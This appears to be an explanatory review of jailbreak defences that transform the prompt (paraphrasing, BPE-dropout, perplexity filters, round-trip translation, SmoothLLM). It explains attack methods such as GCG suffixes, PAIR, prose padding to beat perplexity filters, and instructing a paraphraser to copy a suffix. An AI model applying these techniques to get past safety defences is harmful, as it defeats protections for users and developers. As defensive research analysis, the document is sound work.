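# Input-transformation defences against jailbreaks: paraphrasing, SmoothLLM and backtranslation

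## What these defences try to stop, and how their success is measured

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained language model answer a request it would normally refuse. Developers can respond by retraining the model, filtering its inputs and outputs, or changing the text that reaches it. Input-transformation defences alter the prompt and leave the target model (the model under attack) as it is.

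Three well-known examples appeared in 2023 and 2024. The simplest is paraphrasing. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had a second language model reword each prompt before the target model saw it. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed querying the target model on many randomly damaged copies of a prompt and taking a vote. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) introduced backtranslation in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*. Despite its name, the method involves no translation between languages. A language model reads the target model's answer and guesses what request could have produced it, and the target model then receives that guess as a fresh prompt.

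Paraphrasing and backtranslation depend heavily on the target model already refusing the harmful request when it is stated plainly, without disguise or added text. SmoothLLM depends on this too. The defences try to return the prompt to a form that the model's own training can handle, and Wang and colleagues concede that their defence, backtranslation, may do nothing for a model without safety training.

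### Why a reworded request gets an answer

The usual explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two ways in which safety training fails.

Wei and colleagues called one reason jailbreaks work "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, a prompt might include an instruction to open the reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model follows it because the instruction looks harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. But in the text the model learned from, a refusal almost never follows such an opening, so the model is most likely to continue with an answer. The exact opening matters, since GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful material when the researchers replaced the phrase with "Hello!".

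The other is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a far larger and more varied body of text in pretraining than in safety training, so it gains abilities that safety training doesn't cover. The standard example is Base64, a scheme for writing data as letters and digits. Large models can follow instructions in Base64, but their safety training probably included few or no examples of refusing such instructions. The same gap exists for ciphers, odd spellings and unusual output formats.

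Wei and colleagues built attacks on these two ideas that succeeded on more than 96% of their test prompts against models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. This is fairly good support for the hypotheses, though an attack can work for reasons other than the ones that inspired it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the causes as insufficiently understood and the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported evidence for mismatched generalisation. Its tests combined several attack techniques, on the idea that a model may resist each one alone but fail against the combination.

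Rewording a prompt into ordinary English could restore the refusal if the prompt works because it looks like nothing in the safety training, but a good paraphrase will keep a persuasive frame. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the paraphraser reworded a role-play scenario and its instruction on how to begin the reply, and GPT-3.5-turbo answered the new version just as it had answered the original.

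### Gibberish suffixes and fluent rewrites

Most tests of these defences use one or both of two automated attacks from 2023.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). This attack leaves the original request intact and appends an adversarial suffix of about 20 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Over hundreds of steps, the program searches for a suffix by swapping tokens to raise the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing to the request. The attacker needs the model's parameters because the search uses gradients, which measure how the model's output would shift if the input changed slightly. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish.

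In tests on single requests, GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 requests against Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, and on 56 of 100 against Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. The suffixes also worked on models whose parameters the attackers had never seen. When Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each request and counted a success if any worked, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 86.6% of requests, GPT-4 to 46.9% and Claude 2 to 2.1%.

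*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attack that uses one language model to jailbreak another and needs no gradients. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The attacking model then uses the prompt, reply and score to write a new prompt. The resulting prompts are fluent and often include an invented scenario or an appeal to authority. PAIR used at most 90 queries per request, compared with roughly 256,000 for GCG. It succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna-13B, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama-2-7B-Chat and none against Claude 2.

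A GCG suffix depends on an exact sequence of characters, so almost any change to it can make the attack fail. A PAIR prompt depends on its meaning, which careful paraphrasing preserves. A defence that performs very well against GCG may therefore do much less against PAIR.

### What happens to a prompt

Each defence produces one or more altered prompts, has the target model answer them, and uses a rule to decide what the user sees. Here is what each method does to the harmless prompt "Which vegetables grow well in a shady garden?"

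| Method | What the target model reads | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | "What vegetables can I plant where there is little sun?" | The answer to the paraphrase |
| Character damage, as in SmoothLLM | "Whi#h vegetabl7s grow wekl in a shady gaQden?", plus other copies with different damage | An answer to one copy that agrees with the majority vote |
| Backtranslation | First the original prompt; then a request inferred from the answer, such as "Name some vegetables that tolerate shade" | The first answer, unless the model refuses the inferred request |

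The damaged copy has 4 of its 45 characters replaced, a rate of about 10%. A person can still read it, and so can most chat models.

When a harmful request ends with a GCG suffix, a paraphraser tends to drop the suffix because it has no meaning to preserve. SmoothLLM's random character changes break the exact string. Backtranslation lets the target model write the harmful answer but withholds it from the user and infers a request from it. The inferred request is likely to be blunt, and if the target model refuses it, the user gets a stock refusal.

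Wang and colleagues argue for working from the answer because the attacker writes the prompt but not the answer. That makes manipulation harder but far from impossible, since the prompt has a lot of influence over the answer.

### Success rates, access and adaptation

Researchers measure an attack by its attack success rate, or ASR. Take n harmful requests, run the attack on each, and let a judge J return 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Then

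ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

and the defence success rate, DSR, is 1 − ASR. A DSR means little without the figure for the same model undefended. Against GCG, Wang and colleagues measured a DSR of 8% for Vicuna-13B with no defence at all and 66% for Llama-2-13B. A defence that reaches 98% on both has stopped nearly every attack that worked on Vicuna, whereas on Llama-2 the model's own training had already done two thirds of the job.

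The score also depends on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and the defence, including the model's parameters. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read outputs. A grey-box attacker knows some parts of the system but not others, which might include the paraphrasing model or its instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker sees the probabilities behind each output or only the final text.

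Researchers disagree about which attackers a defence should be tested against. Jain and colleagues regard white-box robustness as an aspiration and grey-box robustness as the sensible target, because commercial providers keep their parameters secret and anyone who has a model's parameters can fine-tune away its refusals without needing a jailbreak. They also cap the attacker's computing budget, so a defence gets credit for increasing the computation an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues reject the cap because they want to know whether a defence works, and they don't think it does if a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors can break it. Both positions are reasonable for their own purpose. A company deciding whether to add a cheap layer of protection cares how much computing an attack would take, while a claim that a defence is robust has to hold even against an attacker willing to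 use that much.

The last distinction is between static and adaptive attacks. In a static attack, the attacker prepares prompts without regard to the defence, and the evaluator replays them against it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimises the prompts against the defended system. Wang and colleagues write the static attack's prompt as A(S₀, M) and the adaptive attack's as A(S₀, D∘M), where S₀ is the clean request, M the model, D the defence, A the attack, and D∘M the model with its defence wrapped around it. PAIR always uses replies to refine its prompts, so it is adaptive with respect to the defence if those replies come from the defended model and static if they come from the bare model.

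*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, calls evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Nasr and colleagues supported this view in 2025, when their adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences, most at success rates above 90%.

### The judge's share of the score

Everything above depends on J, and J is less solid than the formula makes it look. A judge can be a person, a language model with grading instructions, a trained classifier, or a crude rule that searches the answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a jailbreak if it finds none. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and answers. Four of the six show how far apart they can be:

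| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Harmless answers counted as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Refusal-phrase rule | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned BERT, a small language model | 66% | 4% | 74% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard for their main experiments because they would rather undercount jailbreaks than overcount them. It missed many real jailbreaks in the comparison, so PAIR's reported success rates may well be too low. They reported a 2% success rate for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported 56%. The two teams used different requests as well as different judges, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the judge, but it is a good reason not to compare percentages across papers.

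The threshold for counting a jailbreak matters as much as the choice of judge. In the backtranslation study, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 10, and an attack counted as successful only if the rating was 10. For one published set of persuasive prompts, the study instead used a scale from 1 to 5 and counted any rating above 1 as a jailbreak, although the creators of those prompts had required a 5. The study's main results table therefore mixes a rule that makes defences look better with one that makes them look worse. Comparisons between defences against the same attack are still reasonably reliable, because the same rule applied to every defence, but the absolute numbers are less reliable.

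Confused answers are hard to score, and a defence that damages prompts will sometimes cause them by leaving the model unable to understand the question. Wei and colleagues sorted their results into three classes and put such answers under "unclear", along with off-topic replies such as a recipe for a bath bomb in reply to a question about bombs. A refusal-phrase rule, which Jain and colleagues used, has no such class. They show a reply in which Vicuna, given a heavily broken-up prompt, apologises and asks for more context. A rule that lists the apology as a refusal phrase would count this reply as a refusal, but if Vicuna had asked for context without apologising, the reply would count as a jailbreak. Jain and colleagues also checked by hand that the answers in this experiment were coherent, which a phrase count alone cannot show.

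### The precedent in image classification

The idea of cleaning up an input before a model processes it predates chatbots. Researchers in computer vision found that tiny changes to an image, often invisible to a person, could make a classifier mislabel it. One response was to preprocess the image, by denoising or re-encoding it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes. Another was randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and picks the most common label. Robey and colleagues cite randomised smoothing as the motivation for SmoothLLM.

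Many of the preprocessing and randomised defences did very well in their authors' tests. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explained why those results were misleading in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The strongest attacks on image classifiers follow gradients to search for images that fool the classifier. If a defence includes a step with no usable gradient, or a random step that changes the gradient every time, such images still exist but the search fails to find them. The paper calls this effect obfuscated gradients.

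They also showed how to get round it. Where a preprocessing step g returns something close to its input, the attacker can run the image through g as normal and then, when calculating the gradient, pretend that g did nothing. The result is slightly wrong but good enough to steer by. Where a defence picks a random transformation t, the attacker averages over many draws, using the fact that the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

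∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

where f is the classifier and x the image. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. On one defence that transformed images before classifying them, accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more published defences, whose developers had this time tried to run adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy broke them all, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that evaluators have to tailor the attack to each defence by hand.

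It is unclear how far this carries over to text. Text is made of discrete tokens, which makes gradient search slow and clumsy, and Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. They thought simple defences might therefore last longer for text, but said that a better optimiser could end this advantage. Attackers also do not have to use gradients. PAIR relies on the target model's replies, and people find jailbreaks by trial and error.

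In the backtranslation study, Wang and colleagues ran PAIR both with and without access to the defended system. They ran GCG only on the undefended model, because GCG needs the probability of a particular output, which is awkward to define for a system with several stages. They acknowledge this gap and call for stronger white-box attacks. Their 98% score against GCG on Vicuna-13B therefore covers only suffixes optimised without the defence in place.

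## Paraphrasing and retokenising the prompt

In the paraphrase defence, a second model receives the prompt with a one-line instruction to reword it, and the target model answers only the reworded version. Jain and colleagues took the idea from image defences that re-encode a picture before classifying it. They hoped that a paraphraser would preserve the meaning of an ordinary instruction but fail to reproduce an attacker's exact tokens.

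The paraphraser was GPT-3.5-turbo, run at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that lets the wording vary between runs) with its output capped at 100 tokens. The attack was GCG, which optimised 20-token suffixes over 500 steps against two open models at once, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. The suffixes were then tested on both models and on Alpaca-7B, which was not used in the optimisation.

### What paraphrasing did to GCG suffixes

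| Target model | ASR of the plain request, no attack | ASR with suffix, no paraphrasing | ASR with suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

On Vicuna, the suffixes raised the attack success rate from 5% to 79%, and paraphrasing brought it back to 5% without turning any failed attacks into successes. Paraphrasing brought Guanaco's rate to within two points of its rate with no attack, but the model still answered a third of the harmful requests. Alpaca answered 95% of them even without the suffixes, which left almost no increase for paraphrasing to reverse.

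Paraphrasing mostly restores the model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. Anyone considering this defence could predict most of its effect by sending the model harmful requests without a jailbreak and counting the refusals.

These results are from 2023, on small models that have long since been replaced, and were scored with the refusal-phrase rule. But the finding about GCG has held up in at least one retest. *AutoDAN* (2023), which introduced an automated attack that writes fluent jailbreak prompts, tested the same defence on Vicuna-7B with 100 requests. Paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate from 97% to 6%, and the researchers confirmed that GPT-3.5-turbo had usually dropped the garbled suffix from its paraphrases. AutoDAN's fluent prompts still succeeded 68% of the time, down from 97%.

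Rewording can even help the attacker. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts that people write by hand and share, tested paraphrasing as an attack. When a language model reworded the most effective prompts in the study's collection, their success rate rose from 48% to 69% with one paraphrasing instruction and to 71% with another.

Selection probably explains part of why paraphrasing wrecks GCG attacks but improves hand-written ones. Almost any change makes a GCG suffix worse, but the hand-written prompts started at 48%, which left as much room to go up as to go down. An attacker can also keep rewording until something works, whereas the defence rewords once and can't control whether the change helps or hurts the attack.

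A more recent test gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) ran a paraphrase defence on 20 role-play and obfuscated prompts, with each target model paraphrasing its own prompts. The attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. It rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B, but that is a difference of two prompts and could easily be chance. Their refusal-phrase rule also missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, which were common in Llama-3.1-8B's replies, so the 45% may well be too high.

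Niloy and Rahaman suggest that paraphrasing might remove some framing that Mistral's refusals depend on, but they say they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that paraphrasing may return a model to its normal behaviour, which was much less safe for Mistral than for Llama-3.1-8B. In their main experiment, a language-model judge rated Mistral's answers as at least partly harmful for 46% of plain harmful requests, compared with none for Llama-3.1-8B.

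### When the paraphraser refuses

Alpaca's drop from 96% to 88% needs another explanation, because 88% is lower than its success rate with no attack. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes recognised a harmful request and replied with a refusal instead of a paraphrase, so the request never reached Alpaca. An attacker therefore has to get past the paraphraser's safety training as well as any the target has, and the paraphraser's refusals can help even when the target has none.

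How much paraphrasing helps depends on the prompt. When a jailbreak only attaches gibberish to a request, the request is still stated bluntly and the paraphraser can recognise it. Hand-written jailbreaks put the request inside a story or a persona, and one that gets past the target model may get past the paraphraser too. In *Do Anything Now*, ChatGPT was asked to paraphrase hand-written jailbreaks and refused fewer than 1% of them.

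It also depends on how the developer sets up the paraphraser, which later studies have done in incompatible ways. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) told GPT-4 to rewrite the text even if it was harmful and not to refuse, deliberately removing the paraphraser's refusal as a second barrier. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini and sent the user a fixed refusal whenever the paraphraser failed or returned nothing. Both list the defence as Jain and colleagues' paraphrasing, but their scores for it can't be compared.

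A strict paraphraser also has drawbacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on defences for Google's Gemini models, describes paraphrasing as an extra layer of filtering but warns of problems if the paraphraser's safety training is stricter than the target model's. The paraphraser will then presumably block requests that the target would rightly have answered.

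### Breaking words into smaller tokens

Paraphrasing changes a prompt a great deal, and Jain and colleagues found that it lowered the quality of ordinary answers. They also tried retokenisation, a milder option that splits the same text into different tokens.

Most chat models divide text into tokens with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To tokenise a prompt, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order, so it always divides a given string the same way. But other sequences of tokens from the vocabulary can spell the same text. For example, the Llama 3 tokeniser divides "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also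 in its vocabulary (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*).

BPE-dropout skips each merge with probability p. When p is 0 the tokenisation is normal, and when p is 1 the text is split into single characters and bytes. At values in between, a word such as "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". Jain and colleagues expected the random splits to disrupt a GCG suffix but not ordinary text, since models see plenty of misspelt and broken words in training.

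They tried dropout rates from 0 to 0.8, averaged four runs at each, and found that 0.4 worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. This is what happened at that rate:

| Target model | Suffix, normal tokens | Suffix, 0.4 dropout | No attack, normal tokens | No attack, 0.4 dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

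Retokenisation stopped about a third of the successful attacks on Vicuna, compared with more than 90% for paraphrasing. Even with no attack in the prompt, it raised the success rate of harmful requests to Vicuna from 6% to 11%. Falcon answered most harmful requests anyway, so its results are of little use in judging the defence.

Jain and colleagues inferred that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests that are tokenised normally, and works less well when the tokens change. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, but someone reading the prompt could not see the change in tokens.

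Geh and colleagues provide support for the inference. They first used multiple-choice questions to check that models still understand text in unusual tokenisations, and found that accuracy declined only gradually as the tokenisation moved away from the normal one. They then sampled random tokenisations of a single harmful request. The models complied more as the tokenisation became less normal, although Llama 3 became less useful again with the most unusual ones, perhaps because it understood the request less well.

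Geh and colleagues got much stronger results when they searched for the most effective tokenisation. On a standard set of harmful requests, the search raised Llama 3's average score for useful harmful answers from 0.023 to 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.073 for GCG. An attacker can do this only by choosing the tokens as well as the text, and random dropout wouldn't usually produce the worst-case tokenisation. Still, a defence that makes the tokenisation of every prompt more unusual moves prompts towards the region where refusals are weakest.

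Jain and colleagues suggested fixing this by using BPE-dropout during fine-tuning, so that the model learns to refuse broken-up requests too. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) found that fine-tuning a small Llama model with BPE-dropout made it more accurate on unusual tokenisations. Other ways of randomising the tokens worked as well or better, possibly because BPE-dropout favours some divisions of a word and rarely produces others. These experiments used language tasks, so it is not yet known whether the training would carry over to refusals.

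Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on retokenisation, using a suffix of separate single characters, which dropout can't split any further. With dropout on, it did no better than the original suffixes, and on Vicuna it succeeded 11% of the time, the same rate as plain requests. This was a fairly weak test, because they optimised the suffix with dropout off. The natural attack would optimise it over many random tokenisations at once, as Athalye and colleagues averaged over random transformations of an image, but the paper doesn't report one.

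Later comparisons can also understate how well retokenisation works. *SafeDecoding* (2024) used it as one of its baselines with a dropout rate of 0.2, citing Jain and colleagues, who had found that 0.4 worked best.

### The perplexity filter

The third simple defence in the same paper detects suspicious prompts and leaves their wording alone. It uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt X of n tokens,

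log PPL(X) = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gives to a token after reading the ones before it. Fluent English scores low and a GCG suffix scores very high. The filter blocks any prompt above a threshold T.

Jain and colleagues set the threshold T to the highest perplexity of any plain request in their list of harmful requests, so every plain harmful request passes. The filter detects gibberish, and the target model's training has to handle harmful requests. They also built a windowed version, which splits the prompt into ten-token chunks and blocks it if any chunk's perplexity exceeds the threshold. Across five models, the two filters caught nearly every GCG prompt.

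They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. The new attack minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − α) L_target + α L_ppl

Here L_target is low when the target model starts to comply, L_ppl is low when the suffix is fluent, and α sets the balance between them. At α = 0.1, nearly all suffixes got past the filter that averages over the whole prompt, but only about 20% got past the windowed filter. With more weight on fluency, the suffixes stopped working as jailbreaks, so GCG could not find strings that were both fluent and effective.

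Shortening the suffix from twenty tokens to ten raised the attack's average success rate before filtering from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed the ten-token window from 17% to 32%. Jain and colleagues still concluded that the filter withstands the optimisers of the time in the white-box setting, which seems a little generous given how much shortening the suffix helped. They were more worried about ordinary users, because the filter flagged nearly one in ten harmless prompts. They therefore suggested sending flagged prompts to the paraphraser and everything else straight to the target, so that a harmless prompt flagged by mistake gets a slightly worse answer instead of being blocked.

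The version that averages over the whole prompt has since proved very easy to beat. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested whether defences could stop an attacker from making a model write the harmless word "purple". The averaged filter blocked all their GCG suffixes, but when they placed ordinary prose in front of the prompt, the combined defence success rate of the filter and specially trained models fell from 100% to between 0% and 24%.

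If 20 tokens of plain request average 3 on the log scale and 20 tokens of suffix average 10, the whole prompt averages 6.5. Adding 400 tokens of easy prose at 2 each lowers the average to about 2.4, which is less than the plain request's average on its own.

Kim and colleagues' view that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop this attack seems too strong for filters that use windows, because the suffix still fills some windows however much prose surrounds it. *LatentBreak* (2025) blocked any prompt whose most surprising ten-token window exceeded a threshold, and GCG's success rate fell to near zero across the open models it tested. The study's own attack, which searches for fluent wording instead of appending gibberish, kept a substantial success rate, so a windowed filter offers little protection against attackers who avoid gibberish.

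### Rewording by translation

Another way to reword a prompt is to translate it into another language and back. Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, proposed this for fluent attacks such as PAIR, which perplexity filters can't detect. They expected translation to replace careful, indirect wording with common words, making the harmful idea easier for the target model to recognise. In their example, "driving while under the influence" became "drunk driving".

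PAIR prompts written for four models became 6% to 7% shorter after translation through three languages. They also contained almost 20% fewer words from outside a list of 3,000 common English words.

In their main experiment, Yung and colleagues used PAIR prompts that succeeded against Vicuna 98% of the time. Using Google Translate to translate the prompts into one randomly chosen language and back cut this to 52%. Three random languages cut it to about 31%, and adding more barely helped. Three languages from outside the Indo-European family, to which English belongs, cut it to 26%, about as good as five random ones. Yung and colleagues suggest that unrelated languages force the translator to use more general terms.

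The version with three unrelated languages stopped about 70% of PAIR attacks on average across Vicuna, GPT-4, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, and over 70% of GCG attacks on Vicuna. It also stopped more PAIR attacks than several kinds of rewording by GPT-4, such as substituting synonyms. However, translation made GPT-4 much less accurate on precise questions. It solved 435 of 500 school maths problems in their original form, but only 357 after they had been translated and then translated back.

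These results are impressive for a defence that needs no second language model. But Yung and colleagues only replayed PAIR prompts and report no attack in which PAIR received feedback on the translated versions. The selection effect applies here as well, since a success rate that starts at 98% can hardly rise. In *Do Anything Now*, translating hand-written jailbreaks into Chinese and back once raised their success rate from 48% to 60%.

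There is also older evidence that attackers can plan for translation. *Lost In Translation* (2023) studied adversarial examples, small changes to a text that make a language model err. Round-trip translation stopped the existing attacks with little effort. The researchers then added machine translation to the attack's search, so that it kept only changes that still worked after round-trip translation, and these got past the defence.

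*AdvBDGen* (2024) found something similar for backdoors, which are trigger phrases that an attacker plants in a model during training to switch on bad behaviour later. Triggers written as natural sentences survived round-trip translation through French, Russian and Spanish. This isn't a direct test of the method used by Yung and colleagues, who deliberately avoided Indo-European languages like these three, but it does show that ordinary translation tends to preserve natural sentences.

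### Getting a string through the paraphraser

A paraphraser is itself a language model, and an attacker can attack it. Jain and colleagues described how this would work in two stages. Let M be the target model, P the paraphraser and x the harmful request. The attacker first finds a suffix s such that M answers x + s. Then the attacker looks for a second input z that makes the paraphraser output the first prompt exactly:

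P(z) = x + s

The system's answer to z is M(P(z)), which is the model M's answer to the working jailbreak. The defence relies on the paraphraser P garbling or dropping the suffix, but the second stage of the attack makes P output it.

They tested the second stage with GCG, on an open model whose parameters they had. The optimised input was a long block of gibberish, many times the length of the string it had to produce. The paraphraser returned all ten tokens of that string correctly. (The main text names this paraphraser as Llama-2-7B-Chat and the appendix names it as Vicuna-7B, so it isn't clear which model they broke.)

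Jain and colleagues prove with one example that the attack is possible, but they give no success rate over a set of requests. They also did not attack GPT-3.5-turbo, the paraphraser they used to get their good results, because its parameters are secret.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested paraphrasing against a related attack. The attacker hides an instruction in a text that an AI agent will read, such as an email, and succeeds if the agent carries it out. The agent's own model paraphrased the text first. Strings designed without accounting for the paraphraser succeeded in 53% of 100 test cases on an agent built on Vicuna-7B, and in 8% on one built on Llama-3-8B. Two-stage strings, which did account for it, succeeded in 79% and 54%. The attacker had full access to both the agent and the paraphraser,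 and Zhan and colleagues left tests of weaker attackers to future work.

Jain and colleagues expected the attack to be harder in the grey-box case, where the paraphraser and its instruction are hidden, but did not test this. The attacker would have to optimise z on another paraphraser and hope that it transfers to the hidden one. The hidden paraphraser would then have to copy a meaningless string exactly, which is hard to achieve with a transferred attack, particularly when the paraphraser's wording varies from run to run.

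But the second stage, getting the suffix past the paraphraser, may not need any optimisation. In the "purple" experiment, Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT as the paraphraser, and it stopped nearly all the GCG suffixes. They then added a plain English request to leave the suffix unchanged, and ChatGPT complied often enough to bring the defence success rates down to 10%, 18% and 38% on three models. They needed the target models' parameters to find the suffixes, but they only had to know that the paraphraser was there to get past it.

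This makes it much less reassuring to keep the paraphraser's parameters secret. It doesn't test the second barrier, because ChatGPT had no reason to refuse a question about the colour purple but might have refused a truly harmful request. None of these three studies tested the case that matters most to a company using the defence, in which the attacker has to get a harmful request past a commercial paraphraser that can refuse it.

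## SmoothLLM: voting over randomly altered copies of a prompt

A plain English request was enough to make a paraphraser copy a GCG suffix unchanged. SmoothLLM uses a few lines of code to change characters in the prompt at random, so there is no rewriting model for an attacker to instruct. Robey and colleagues wanted a defence that needs no retraining and works even on commercial models that outsiders can only query.

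### How the vote works

SmoothLLM handles every prompt in the same way, whether or not it contains an attack:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt.
2. It alters q% of the characters in each copy, choosing them at random. Call the altered copies Q₁ to Q_N.
3. The target model M answers every copy.
4. A judge J marks each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not.
5. SmoothLLM takes a vote, V, by comparing the share of answers marked 1 with a threshold γ.
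6. The user sees one answer, picked at random from those whose mark agrees with the vote.

The vote is

V = 1 if [J(M(Q₁)) + … + J(M(Q_N))] / N > γ, and V = 0 otherwise

Robey and colleagues set γ to 1/2 unless they say otherwise, which makes this an ordinary majority vote. A tie counts as safe because the share of jailbroken answers has to exceed the threshold, so with two copies, one harmless answer is enough for a safe vote.

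Oddly, this means three copies protect less well than two. Suppose each copy of an attack has a 30% chance of getting a harmful answer. With two copies, both have to succeed, which happens 9% of the time. With three copies, the attacker needs only two successes, and the chance rises to about 22%.

There are three ways to alter a copy. Here is each one at 10% damage, which for this 45-character question means four characters:

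| Type | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Adds a random character after each chosen position | "Whi#ch vegetablkes growW well in a shady gar!den?" |
| Swap | Replaces each chosen character with a random one | "Which vegGtables grow well!in a sh4dy gardeR?" |
| Patch | Replaces one unbroken run of characters | "Which vegetables gr%x7Kell in a shady garden?" |

The new characters come from a fixed set of 100 letters, digits and symbols. The program alters characters throughout the prompt, including in the request, because it has no information about whether there is a suffix or where it starts.

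### Why a few changed characters are enough

GCG searches for an exact sequence of tokens. Changing one character in the middle of a token usually makes the tokeniser divide that text differently, which can replace the token with two or three others.

The GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, about 95 of them in the suffix. At a 10% rate, SmoothLLM changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. Nine changes scattered over the suffix's 20 tokens would hit seven or eight of them, so altering 10% of the characters disturbs more than a third of the tokens GCG optimised.

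Robey and colleagues checked this by damaging only the suffixes and leaving the requests intact. At nearly every level of damage they tried, from 5% to 20%, the attack success rate at least halved. At 10% it fell below 1% for some types of damage, though they name inserts and patches in the text of their paper and swaps in the chart's caption. Based on this observation, they assumed that a suffix always fails once some fixed number of its characters change, and built a mathematical guarantee on that assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra, in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, object that the assumption rarely holds in practice.

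An attack might still succeed on a single damaged copy, because the changes can miss the characters it depends on. Voting over several copies makes the outcome depend less on luck. If each damaged copy has a 20% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least six of ten copies do so, giving the attack a majority, is about 0.6%.

But voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. If an attack has an 80% chance of succeeding on each altered copy, it succeeds about 97% of the time after the vote, compared with 80% if the system simply answered one altered copy. SmoothLLM therefore works very well against attacks that usually fail on altered copies, but it can increase the success rate of attacks that usually survive the alterations.

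### The original results

The 2023 experiments used Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, with GCG suffixes for AdvBench, the list of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. Without a defence, the suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2. Damaging 5% of the characters halved both rates. With swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%.

Even two copies helped a lot. These are the attack success rates at 10% damage:

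| Target model | No defence | Insert | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

Patches probably did worst because they often miss the suffix. For a prompt of average length, more than a third of the possible patches fall entirely within the request.

The success rates for two copies are hard to reconcile with the claim that altering 10% of a suffix brings the success rate below 1%. With two copies, an attack succeeds only if both answers are harmful, so it should succeed no more often than with one. But the success rate with two copies was at least 13.9% on Vicuna.

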